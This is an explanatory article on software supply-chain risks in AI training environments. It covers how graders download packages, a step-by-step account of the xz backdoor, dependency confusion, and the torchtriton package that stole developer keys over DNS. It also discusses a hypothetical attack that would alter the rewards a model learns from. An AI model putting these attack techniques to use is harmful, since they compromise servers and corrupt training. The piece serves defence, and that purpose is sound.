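# Compromised Software Dependencies in AI Training Environments: Lessons from the xz Backdoor

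## What outside code does a training environment run?

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker changes a shared component, such as a compression library or a Python package, and everyone who installs the changed version runs the attacker's code. Nearly all modern software is open to such attacks because it depends on open-source components that strangers write and maintain.

Companies that train AI models also have this problem in their training environments. Much of a current model's skill at programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. The software that presents and scores those tasks includes large amounts of code that the company did not write. The known supply-chain attacks stole credentials or opened access to machines. Nobody has publicly documented one that altered the scores a model learned from.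 Such an attack is a reasoned possibility, and how seriously to take it depends on what a training environment installs, when it does so, and who controls the servers it downloads from.

### From task to reward

A training environment is the software that gives a model a task, lets it act and scores the result. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where its commands run. It reads and edits files and runs programs until it stops or runs out of time. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Another program, the grader, then checks the result, usually by running tests, and returns a number called the reward, which is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

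The training algorithm uses that number to adjust the model's weights so that the actions in well-rewarded rollouts become more likely. One common method runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. The update then strengthens the actions in the two passing attempts, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and weakens those in the other six, in proportion to 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. In this basic form, the algorithm receives no other information about the quality of the work, so an incorrect reward changes the weights as much as a correct one would.

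Most coding tasks of this sort start as a pull request, a proposed change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba converts pull requests into tasks. The bug report becomes the task description, and the tests that accompanied the human fix are used to build the grader. An AI agent installs whatever the project needs and writes a script, `evaluation.sh`, whose exit code shows whether an attempt passes. The script must fail on the buggy version of the project and succeed on the repaired one, and it must do so by running the project's code rather than searching the source text for the expected change. The container must therefore hold everything the project needs in order to run.

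### One task, layer by layer

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects. It is meant for testing finished models, but collections made for training follow the same design, and its build files are public. Epoch AI, a research group, reproduced the files for one randomly chosen task, a bug in the web framework Django labeled `django__django-13371`. The files contain instructions for building a container image, a frozen file system from which any number of identical containers can start.

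| Layer | What the build files install | What fixes the version |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | Ubuntu 22.04 | A tag, which the publisher can move to a newer image |
| System packages | A long list from Ubuntu's servers, including Python and pip | Only the Ubuntu release |
| Installer from the web | A Miniconda shell script from Anaconda's server | A version number in the file name, with no check of the contents |
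| Language runtime | Python 3.6, with a pip of its own | "3.6" and nothing finer |
| Language packages | Django's test requirements, from the Python registry PyPI | Mostly minimum versions, such as asgiref 3.3.2 or later |
| Task repository | Django from GitHub, plus any dependency still missing | A git commit ID, for Django's own code |
| Test runner | A script in Django's repository | The same commit ID |

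Django is the only item in the table whose exact contents are fixed, because it is identified by a git commit ID. This ID is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the underlying files changes. Everything else in the table depends to some degree on what the servers offered on the day of the build, and Epoch AI notes that two images built from the same files at different times may differ for this reason. Other tasks in the set fix even less. For example, those from the plotting library matplotlib install the test runner pytest without specifying a version.

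The environment also installs packages that the visible list leaves out. Django's requirements name argon2-cffi, a password-hashing package. That package needs argon2-cffi-bindings, which needs cffi, which needs pycparser. The last three are transitive dependencies, packages installed only because another package needs them.

All of this downloading happens when somebody builds the image. Every rollout that starts from the stored image then runs the same code, including any compromised code. Epoch AI offers ready-made images for 2,290 of the tasks, so users don't have to build their own, but they then rely on whatever Epoch AI's machine downloaded on the day of the build. The 850 Django tasks share 12 environment images, about 70 tasks per image, so a compromised package in one image would be in the environments of dozens of tasks.

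### Graders that download while they score

In the Django example, the grader's code is in place before the model begins, but this is not the case in every environment. Terminal-Bench is a widely used collection of command-line tasks. Its makers also built Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, after finding that people had begun using Terminal-Bench for purposes it was not designed for, including reinforcement learning.

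Harbor's *Tutorial* contains every file of a small task in which the model must create a pair of SSH keys, the files that let a user log in to a remote machine. The image is Ubuntu 24.04 plus one system package. Once the model has finished, Harbor copies the tests into the same container and runs a script, `test.sh`, which does the following:

1. It refreshes Ubuntu's package list and installs the download tool curl.
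2. It fetches an installer for uv, a Python package manager, from the website of uv's maker Astral, and feeds the text straight into the shell.
3. It has uv supply Python 3.12 and pytest 8.4.1.
4. It runs three short tests and writes 1 to a file called `reward.txt` if they pass, or 0 if they don't.

The grader downloads code at scoring time and repeats the download for every rollout that starts from a fresh container. The tests import only Python's standard library, but the script that runs them depends on Ubuntu's servers, Astral's servers and PyPI.

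The Python part is small enough to count in full. There is one direct dependency, pytest, and on Linux with Python 3.12 it has four transitive ones: iniconfig, packaging, pluggy and pygments. The script carries a version pin for pytest, an instruction to install exactly 8.4.1. For the other four, pytest's metadata accepts a range of versions, and uv normally takes the newest that fits. Four of the five packages in this grader can therefore change between one rollout and the next without anybody editing the task. (A lockfile, which lists an exact version for all five, would close that particular gap.)

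This practice is deliberate. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the guide for task contributors, forbids putting test dependencies in the image and requires the test script to install them. Harbor's *Task Structure* keeps the convention, and its shortest example runs pytest with no version number. The motive is probably to keep the tests away from the model, since Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists copying tests into the image as a common error that the newer format prevents. That is a good reason to leave the test files out of the image, but a much weaker reason to leave out pytest, which reveals nothing about the answer.

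The same page also describes a change in how rewards are produced. In Terminal-Bench, a parser outside the task converted the test output into a reward, whereas in Harbor the task's own script produces the reward inside the container, alongside any newly installed packages. The program that drives the model may also be in the container, because Harbor installs many agents there directly with apt and pip.

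Other designs avoid the late downloads. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) puts each project and all its dependencies into the image beforehand, so the tests don't need to install anything over the network when they run. *SWE-Hub* (2026) ties each task to an image digest, the hash of one exact image, whereas Harbor's sample configuration names an image by tag.

### How a package arrives, and when its code runs

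A package is a named, versioned bundle of code, and a registry is a server that distributes packages. When someone types `pip install` and a package name, pip looks up the name in a registry. The default is PyPI, but a setting can replace it with another registry or add a second one. Pip then picks a version, normally the newest that satisfies every constraint, reads which other packages that version requires, and repeats the process for each of them until nothing is missing. This process, called dependency resolution, can turn one line in a task file into a dozen downloads.

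Each download is either a wheel or a source distribution. A wheel is a zip archive of finished files that pip copies into place. A source distribution contains source code and build instructions, and the receiving machine has to build the package before installing it.

People tend to assume that a malicious package does nothing until a program uses it. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, shows why this is wrong. Code in a Python package can run at three moments:

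- **At installation.** A source distribution may include a script called `setup.py`, which runs during the build and can do anything the installing user can do. A wheel has no such step.
- **At import.** When a program loads a package, Python executes the package's `__init__.py` file.
- **At interpreter start.** Python reads files ending in `.pth` in its package folder every time it starts. They exist to list extra directories, but they can also hold a line of code, and Python executes it. A file named `sitecustomize.py` works in a similar way.

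Package code that runs when Python starts is a particular problem for graders. Cisco Talos built a harmless test package with a `.pth` file that opened the calculator, and the calculator then appeared every time Python started in that environment, whether or not the program used the package. Anyone checking a grader therefore has to know everything in its Python installation, not just what it imports. Installing only wheels protects only against code that runs during installation, since wheels can carry `.pth` files too.

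Importing one package can also run code installed by another, because a package may unpack its files into a different package's folder. In another Cisco Talos demonstration, a project with an unrelated name replaced a function in the data library pandas, and a script that imported pandas in the usual way ran the substitute.

### How many environments there are, and who can change them

Public collections of tasks have grown quickly. SWE-Gym, an early one, has about 2,400 tasks according to *SWE-World* (2026). SWE-smith, which plants artificial bugs in working projects, had 50,908 Python tasks in the revision that *ThunderSync* (2026) records for September 2026. SWE-rebench V2 has 32,079 tasks with ready-made images, from 3,617 projects in 20 languages, and more than 120,000 others with installation instructions. Harbor's *termigen-environments* lists 3,566 terminal tasks.

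Model developers report that their own sets are similar in size or larger. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) over 100,000, while Chen and colleagues count 807,693, drawn from more than 52,000 GitHub projects.

At this scale, no person reads the package lists. For SWE-rebench V2, an AI agent worked through 21,692 projects, trying installation commands and revising them until the test suite ran. Badertdinov and colleagues then ran 583,809 image builds to validate candidate tasks. They checked that tests ran and gave stable results, and they scanned for leaked credentials, but a malicious package that otherwise works properly would pass checks like these. They also warn that outside package sources may change or disappear, and they plan to rebuild the images periodically, which can pull in whatever the registries hold at that time.

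The PyPI registry gets roughly 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its 2026 *Incident Report*, and relies partly on outside security researchers to spot malicious ones.

A package's maintainers can change what it contains. So can anyone who holds one of their publishing tokens (long-lived passwords that let a program upload a release) and anyone who can tamper with the automated workflow that builds the package. The operators of registries and build services could alter files for many packages at once. For the tasks above, these include the operators of Ubuntu's archive, Anaconda's and Astral's download servers, GitHub and PyPI.

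An attacker outside these groups can still publish a new package under a deceptive name. Typosquatting uses a name that people easily mistake for that of a well-known package. Dependency confusion uses the name of a company's private package, and the attacker hopes that an installer will choose the public copy. The genuine project is unchanged, and the attack works only if someone selects the wrong package or a setting causes the installer to select it. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, often typosquats.

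In a takeover, the attacker steals a token or breaks into a release workflow and publishes a malicious version under the package's real name. This happened in 2026 to LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Spelling the name correctly doesn't protect users, and those who always fetch the latest version receive the malicious one first.

A malicious insider is already authorized to publish releases, so they don't need a false name or a stolen key, and there is no break-in to detect. Earning that authorization can take years. Someone spent years earning it for the compression library xz, whose backdoor was discovered in 2024.

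## How did the xz backdoor work, and how was it found?

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems. Its library, liblzma, provides the same compression to other programs. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists the Debian and RPM package installers and the Linux kernel among them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use xz. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained the project alone for most of its life.

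On 24 February 2024 Collin's co-maintainer, who went by the name Jia Tan, released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. It let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while trying to work out why logins on some of his machines were slow. He made it public on 29 March, 34 days after the release, in a post to a security mailing list titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Nobody has identified the person or group behind Jia Tan, as Mastronardi (2026) notes in *Half a Second*, a book about the case.

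### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the social side of the attack from mailing-list archives and commit records. His *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first message to 29 October 2021. The message contained a harmless patch that added a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they look fine to Cox even in hindsight. The account was also active elsewhere, and *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 of its patches in several GitHub projects. One of them, sent to the archiving library libarchive in November 2021, replaced a safe printing function with a less safe one. Lins and colleagues call that change suspicious but could not tell whether it was related to xz.

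In spring 2022 two strangers began complaining on the xz mailing list. On 22 April someone called Jigar Kumar protested that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May a Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for his slowness and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar complained again on 7 June, writing, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

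The complainers were probably fake. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and never appeared on the xz list again. This is good circumstantial evidence, though nobody has proved who wrote the messages. Cox thinks the messages worked, but Collin was already working privately with Jia Tan before the harshest ones arrived, so they may have sped up a handover that was coming anyway.

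The handover itself took place in small steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's organization on GitHub |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the bug reports, through an address that forwarded to both maintainers |
| 30 December 2022 | Proven ability to merge changes into the code without Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | A first release of their own, version 5.4.2 |
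| 20 March 2023 | Bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

Release rights mattered most for the later attack. In January 2023, Collin built his last release before the attack, and from then on Jia Tan prepared the files that Linux distributions downloaded. Collin (2024) states in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored releases, and that Collin himself made every release that carries his signature.

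Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages to see what Jia Tan did with this position. Most of the work was ordinary. In 2022 the account mainly contributed code, and in 2023 it mainly did chores such as updating translations, automated tests and the build system. Those chores earned goodwill and gave Jia Tan a reason to change the parts of the project that the attack would use.

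Two changes from 2023 look like preparation for the backdoor. In June, a newcomer called Hans Jansen sent patches that made liblzma use IFUNC, a Linux feature for choosing between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later depended on IFUNC. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch IFUNC off when it tested xz, because the feature clashed with one of the testing tools. Lins and colleagues accept that the clash was real. A bot labeled the request as ready to merge because it came from a listed contact for the project, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it.

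Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the June patches were an honest improvement, since the patches made the library slightly faster. Cox is more suspicious. He found no other trace of Hans Jansen online until March 2024, when someone using that name urged Debian to adopt the second backdoored release.

### How the build added the payload

Most distributions compile xz from a release tarball, an archive that a maintainer prepares and uploads, rather than from the project's git repository, where the history of changes is public. During the build, a script called `configure` inspects the machine and writes a Makefile, a list of instructions that the command `make` follows to compile the program. The tarball normally contains files that git lacks, including `configure` itself and supporting files written in a macro language called m4, so an extra m4 file in an xz tarball was not unusual.

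Jia Tan split the attack between the two places. On 23 February 2024, the account added binary test files to git. A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input properly. The folder's README, written long before Jia Tan joined the project, explained that many of the files had been made by hand and that no better source for them existed. Nobody could be expected to review them byte by byte. Freund later noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

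The files do nothing by themselves. A changed copy of `build-to-host.m4`, a standard support file, activated them, and only the tarballs contained this copy. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, compared it with the original and found a higher serial number, a newer copyright year and a few obscure lines that would have looked plausible to most readers. GitHub's automatically generated source archives, offered on the same release page, did not contain the file.

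When a distribution built its package from the tarball, the following happened:

1. During `configure`, the changed m4 code searched the source folders for a particular marker and found it in one test file, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`. The file was corrupt only because the attacker had swapped certain byte values. The code swapped them back, decompressed the result with xz and ran it as a short shell script.
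2. The short script opened another test file, `good-large_compressed.lzma`. It picked out alternating stretches of the contents, undid a simple substitution cipher, and so obtained a much longer script.
3. The longer script checked whether this was the kind of build the attacker wanted. If so, it inserted lines at scattered points in the Makefile for liblzma, where they resembled the clutter around them.
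4. During `make`, those lines ran the longer script again. This time it decrypted an object file, a piece of already compiled code, from the large test file.
5. The script made an altered copy of `crc64_fast.c`, a genuine xz source file that calculates checksums, and passed the text directly to the compiler. It merged the result with the hidden object file and put the combination in place of the genuine compiled file. `make` then assembled liblzma as usual, and the script deleted its backup copies.

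The altered C code never existed as a file in git or in the tarball, so someone who read all of xz's C source would have found nothing wrong with it. The debugging information also named the genuine source file. The build did leave a trace in the files it opened. Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, built the compromised version and recorded that the compile step opened exactly the two test files named above. A compiler has no normal reason to read test data. The `configure` stage would have been harder to judge, because it reads dozens of xz's test files even in an uncompromised build.

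The script inserted the payload only when all of these conditions held:

- The build was for Linux on x86-64, the usual processor type in PCs and servers.
- It used the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, the tool that joins object files together.
- It produced a shared library with IFUNC switched on.
- It was part of a Debian or RPM package build.

Freund suspects the last condition was meant to frustrate investigators. Someone who compiled the tarball by hand would have got a clean library and might have concluded that the release was safe.

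The attacker also added code to version 5.6.1 that looked for further scripts in other test files, which would have allowed updates without changing the existing files. Cox found no files that used this mechanism.

### From a compression library to the login server

The payload targeted sshd, the OpenSSH program that accepts remote logins on most Linux servers. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions patch sshd to send a readiness notice to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The function that sends the notice is in the libsystemd library, which needed liblzma, so sshd on those systems loaded the compression library as a transitive dependency. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't apply the patch, so their sshd never loaded liblzma this way.

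Loading a library doesn't normally run its functions, and sshd had no reason to compress anything. To get its code to run, the backdoor used IFUNC, a mechanism for choosing between versions of a function when a program starts. Some processors have instructions that speed up checksums, so liblzma contained both a fast version of its checksum function and a general one. At startup, the dynamic loader, which connects programs to their libraries, calls a function known as a resolver. The resolver checks what the processor supports and returns the version to use. The backdoor replaced that check with a call into the attacker's code, which then ran whenever a program that used liblzma started.

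The timing also helped the attacker. The loader keeps a table of the addresses of the library functions a program calls, and anyone who can change an address in that table can substitute their own function. As a defense, many programs, including sshd, have the loader fill in the whole table at startup and then make it read-only. Resolvers run while the loader is still filling in the table, so this setting guaranteed that the attacker's code would run while the table was still writable.

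The code then continued only if the program was `/usr/sbin/sshd`, and it stopped if it found signs of a terminal session or of certain debugging tools. In any other program, it returned the usual information about the processor and did nothing more. In sshd, it registered with the loader's auditing feature, which reports each function as the loader connects it. When the loader reached `RSA_public_decrypt`, the code put its own address in the table and removed itself from the auditing feature.

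Despite its name, `RSA_public_decrypt` checks signatures. sshd calls it when somebody tries to log in with an RSA key or certificate, before authentication is complete. The person logging in supplies the public key, which is mainly a very large number in which an attacker can hide a message.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda published a preliminary account of what happened next, which Patrakov (2024) reposted in reply to Freund's message. The substituted function decrypted the hidden message and checked whether it was signed with the attacker's private Ed448 key. The library contained the matching public key, which is enough to verify a signature but not to make one. If the signature was valid, the function passed the message to the operating system as a command. Otherwise, it called the genuine `RSA_public_decrypt`, and the login went ahead as normal.

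Valsorda stressed that the backdoor allowed remote code execution, not just a login bypass. The attacker needed no account or login session on the server, and Lins and colleagues note that the attacker's commands ran as root, the user with full control of the machine. According to Przymus and Durieux, the backdoor could also bypass the login check by making sshd accept any password.

The signature requirement kept out anyone without the attacker's private key. The signature also covered the server's own key, so a message recorded on its way to one server would not have worked on another. Defenders couldn't find infected servers by scanning the internet, because a server gave no unusual response to anyone without the private key. They had to examine the installed library instead.

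### Five weeks in circulation

An attacker gains little from a release until distributions adopt it. On 27 February, three days after the release of 5.6.0, the Jia Tan account began emailing Richard W.M. Jones, a Fedora developer, to get the new version into Fedora 40.

The attacker may have had a reason to hurry. On 29 February, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, a change that Cox believes would have defeated the attack. The proposal was part of a general effort to reduce libsystemd's dependencies and apparently was not prompted by suspicion. The systemd project accepted it on 5 March, but distributions that had not yet picked up the change would still have been open to the backdoor.

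Meanwhile, from 4 March, developers of Red Hat's distributions saw liblzma errors in Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory. The payload caused these errors because its code relied on a wrong assumption about how a program's memory was laid out. Jia Tan committed a decoy fix on 8 March. The real fix came on 9 March, in new versions of the two test files. According to the commit message, the old files contained random data from Jia Tan's machine, and the new ones used a fixed seed to make them easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed the same day.

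Both versions reached several distributions before the end of the month. Most of the dates below are from Cox's timeline. Linux Compatible, a news site, lists Kali's notice, and a collection of advisories titled *CVSS 10.0 (critical) backdoor in xz* gives details for Arch and the Mac package manager Homebrew.

| System | What it received | Could the payload reach sshd? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | 5.6.0 in unstable from 26 February and in testing from 5 March; Debian moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March | Yes |
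| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | A backdoored version | Yes |
| Kali Linux | A backdoored version | Probably, because Kali is based on Debian |
| Arch Linux | 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | No, because its sshd doesn't load liblzma |
| Gentoo | 5.6.0 | No, for the same reason as Arch |
| Homebrew on macOS | 5.6.1 | No, because the payload was for Linux only |

Arch stated in its notice that its packages contained the backdoor. But the build script was written to insert it only in Debian or RPM package builds, and Arch uses neither format, so its build should not have inserted the backdoor.

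The affected Debian and Fedora editions were development or test versions, which relatively few people run on important servers. The backdoor therefore reached far fewer machines than the figure of nearly 30,000 dependent packages suggests, since that figure describes how far it might have spread. Ubuntu had not yet adopted version 5.6.1 when Jia Tan asked for it on 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian and the other distributions. They soon withdrew the bad versions.

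Over several weeks, Freund had noticed that ssh logins on his Debian unstable machines used a lot of processor time and that Valgrind reported errors. When he timed a login attempt for a nonexistent user, sshd refused it after about 0.3 seconds with the old library and about 0.8 seconds with the new one. For most of the extra time, the payload was searching sshd's memory for the functions it needed.

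The attacker's precautions made the problem harder to diagnose. When Freund started sshd by hand from a terminal, the delay disappeared, because the payload had detected the terminal and stopped. After working out which conditions brought the delay back, he recorded the instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. This led him to liblzma. He first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but the same changes were in the xz project's own tarballs.

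Valsorda thought the discovery looked like luck, and it largely was. Freund is not a security researcher, and if the backdoor had searched sshd's memory more efficiently, the search might have been too quick for anyone to notice. But Valgrind errors had already pointed to the right library on 4 March. People who saw the errors reported them to the project, where Jia Tan, the attacker and a trusted maintainer, gave an explanation that delayed the discovery by almost three weeks.

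### What would this have meant for a training environment?

Anyone who built an image with xz 5.6.1 installed the project's official release, which had a valid signature from an authorized maintainer. Pinning that version would have selected the same malicious file, and its hash would have matched one recorded from the official tarball.

This payload would usually have stayed inactive in a training container, because a typical one doesn't run sshd, and the attacker couldn't normally connect to it from outside if it did. Many task images also start from a stable Linux release, such as the Ubuntu 22.04 image in the Django example, and the backdoored versions had mostly reached pre-release systems. However, researchers later found public container images with the infected library. The machines that host the containers are more exposed, because administrators often log in to them through ssh.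 A host that ran an affected version of Debian would have been open to whoever held the key. That person could have stolen data or credentials, or interfered with anything else on the machine, but there is no evidence that this happened to any AI developer.

The check for `/usr/sbin/sshd` limited the payload to login servers, but the code that made the check ran in every program that loaded the infected liblzma. Python's standard library includes an xz compression module that relies on liblzma, so a grader written in Python can load the library too. An attacker in Jia Tan's position could have written a payload that looked for Python or a test runner instead. Nobody has found such a version of xz, so altering rewards this way remains hypothetical, but Jia Tan did have the access it would require.

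An environment's builders would also have had trouble seeing the injection. It happened on the distribution's build machines, and an image that installs xz with Ubuntu's or Debian's package tool receives only the finished binary. Neither the task's build files nor xz's git history would have shown what that binary contained.

Freund's method may not work in AI training environments either. He was timing an operation that normally takes a fraction of a second, and he knew how long it used to take. An extra half-second would be easy to miss in a rollout that lasts several minutes, particularly if every container started from the same infected image and was equally slow.

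## How do attackers get a fake package installed by its name?

Jia Tan contributed to xz for more than two years before releasing the backdoor, but an attacker who relies on names can skip that work. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The attacker only needs a name that an installer will look up, such as the name of a company's private package, a misspelling of a popular one, or a name that a language model made up.

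### Dependency confusion, step by step

Imagine a company, Northlab, that keeps an internal package called `northlab-scoring` on a private registry. Its graders also need public packages such as pytest, so the build script runs pip with the option `--extra-index-url`. ("Index" is pip's word for a registry.) The option adds the private registry to PyPI instead of replacing PyPI. An attack then goes like this:

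1. The package's name leaks, for example through a dependency list that an employee leaves in a public repository.
2. The attacker sees that nobody has registered `northlab-scoring` on PyPI and publishes a package there under that name, numbered 99.0.0.
3. At the next image build, pip asks both registries for the name and puts every file they offer into one list.
4. From that list, pip installs the highest version that meets the script's constraints, which is the attacker's.

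A constraint on the version helps only if the attacker doesn't know about it:

| The build script asks for | Private registry offers | PyPI offers | pip installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `northlab-scoring` | 2.3.0 | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0, the attacker's |
| `northlab-scoring<3` | 2.3.0 | 99.0.0 | 2.3.0, the genuine one |
| `northlab-scoring<3` | 2.3.0 | 2.99.0 | 2.99.0, the attacker's |
| `northlab-scoring==2.3.0` | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 | Possibly either |

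Even the exact version pin in the last row does not guarantee which package is installed. According to pip's documentation, when several sources offer the chosen version, pip treats them as interchangeable. The documentation also warns that `--extra-index-url` is unsafe for private packages.

The underlying problem, according to *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how Python registries describe their packages, is that installers treat packages with the same name on different registries as the same project, even though they can belong to unrelated people. Users sometimes want this, for instance when a second registry mirrors PyPI or offers builds for other processors, so pip can't simply refuse to merge registries.

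### Birsan's test on real companies

The security researcher Alex Birsan published a demonstration in February 2021. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), he got the idea from a dependency list in a public PayPal project, which named some of PayPal's own packages that were not on the public npm registry.

Birsan then searched forums, JavaScript code and accidentally published internal packages for more such names. Packet Storm's *Obvious Supply Chain Attack Hits Dozens Of Companies* describes how he uploaded packages under these names to npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry, with version numbers higher than those of the real packages. When they ran, his packages reported back to him from inside more than 35 companies, according to Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies*. The title of Birsan's own post names Apple and Microsoft. He earned over $130,000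 in bug bounties (Willison, 2021).

More than three-quarters of the reports came from npm packages, but Birsan cautioned that this did not mean Python or Ruby was safer. He had found private Ruby names for only eight organizations, and four of the eight were vulnerable.

### The torchtriton attack on PyTorch

In December 2022 the same method worked against PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks. PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds on its own index. At the time, the Linux nightlies required a package called torchtriton, which contained Triton, a compiler for GPU code. PyTorch hosted torchtriton only on its own index but designed that index for use alongside PyPI, where nobody had registered the name.

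Somebody registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, and PyTorch (2022) reported that anyone who installed a Linux nightly with pip between 25 and 30 December got that fake package. PyTorch said this happened because PyPI "takes precedence", but pip's documentation describes no such order. More likely, pip chose the fake because its version number was higher than or equal to the real package's.

The fake included the usual Triton functions and an extra program that collected the following:

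- the machine's name, the username, the current folder and the network's name servers
- all environment variables, which often hold access tokens
- the system's lists of known hosts and user accounts
- the user's Git settings and the contents of the `.ssh` folder, where private login keys are usually stored
- the first 1,000 files in the home directory

The program skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more. Ducklin's *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, explains that the program sent data out by cutting it into pieces and disguising each piece as a server name to look up in the DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. All the lookups went to a domain registered on 21 December. Ducklin notes that networks with strict filters on web traffic sometimes don't filter DNS lookups at all. A sandbox that blocks downloads but still resolves names would have the same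 gap.

SC Magazine's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reports that the news site BleepingComputer counted more than 2,300 downloads. Fewer machines probably lost data, because the program ran only when something imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable releases were not exposed.

The uploader later claimed to be a researcher studying dependency confusion and to have told Facebook about the problem on 29 December. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reports that some experts therefore called the warning a false alarm. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) adds that the uploader said they had deleted the data. Ducklin rejected the "false alarm" label with good reason, because the program encrypted the stolen data with a key written into the program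 itself. Anybody who had recorded the lookups could read the data, whatever the uploader intended.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. It took down the nightlies that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the torchtriton name.

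Ducklin observes that people who install nightlies are often developers, who may hold keys to build, test and production servers. At an AI company, those servers could include the machines that run training. A grader for GPU-programming tasks might also have started the program by importing Triton. But the program only copied data, and nobody has connected it with an altered reward.

### Tying each name to one registry

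The simplest fix is to use pip's `--index-url` instead of `--extra-index-url`, which makes pip check only the private registry. That registry must then supply the public packages too, and some registries do this by forwarding requests for unknown names to PyPI. A bug report to the code-hosting company GitLab, *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org*, asked the company to turn off this forwarding by default. If Northlab deleted `northlab-scoring` from a registry that forwards requests, the next request for the package would go to PyPI.

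The newer installer uv has a safer default. It searches the registries for a package's name in order, with PyPI last, and stops at the first match. In all four rows of the table above, uv would have installed the genuine 2.3.0. Astral's *Package indexes*, part of uv's documentation, gives torchtriton as an example of what this rule should prevent. If the private registry lacks the name, uv still looks on PyPI, unless the user has assigned that package to a particular registry.

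Some users also turn the protection off. Arampatzis, in *uv*, describes a project that needed a recent version of the numerical library numpy. PyTorch's index has only older versions, so uv found numpy there, stopped searching and reported an error. Arampatzis fixed this with the setting `unsafe-best-match`, which makes uv choose among all registries for every package in the project, much as pip does. Assigning only PyTorch to PyTorch's index would have solved the problem and kept the protection.

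The Harbor grader described earlier uses uv with only PyPI, so there is no second registry to confuse with the first. That risk appears when a company adds its own packages to a grader or sandbox.

A company can also register its private names on PyPI before anyone else does, as PyTorch did afterwards with its dummy package. Stufft warns that registries may refuse if a name is too generic or their rules forbid reserving names. Registering the names also makes them public, and no company can foresee every name it will need.

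On npm, a company can claim a whole namespace, called a scope. If Northlab owned the `@northlab` scope, only Northlab could publish `@northlab/scoring`. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for supply-chain security, lists this as a common defense. PyPI has no equivalent. *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024) proposed letting organizations reserve prefixes such as `northlab-`, but it was still a draft in June 2026.

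Stufft proposed that installers stop with an error whenever two registries offered the same package name, unless the registries confirmed that it was the same project. Python's packaging maintainers provisionally accepted the proposal in 2023, on condition that PyPI, pip and one other registry implement it. The conditions were never met, and the maintainers rejected the proposal in 2026. People who use pip with two registries still have to protect themselves.

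### Typosquatting and its variants

Typosquatting works against people who use only PyPI and doesn't require a leaked name. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives the example of `loadsh`, which imitated the popular JavaScript library lodash. A related trick, combosquatting, rearranges the words of a longer name. Other fakes borrow a brand, such as a malicious PyPI package that posed as software from the security company SentinelOne in December 2022.

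SLSA points to another source of plausible names, Linux distributions. Ubuntu calls the Python package `requests` `python3-requests`, so someone who turns a list of Ubuntu packages into a list for pip can easily ask PyPI for a name that the maintainers of `requests` never used. Training environments install from both places, as the Django example showed.

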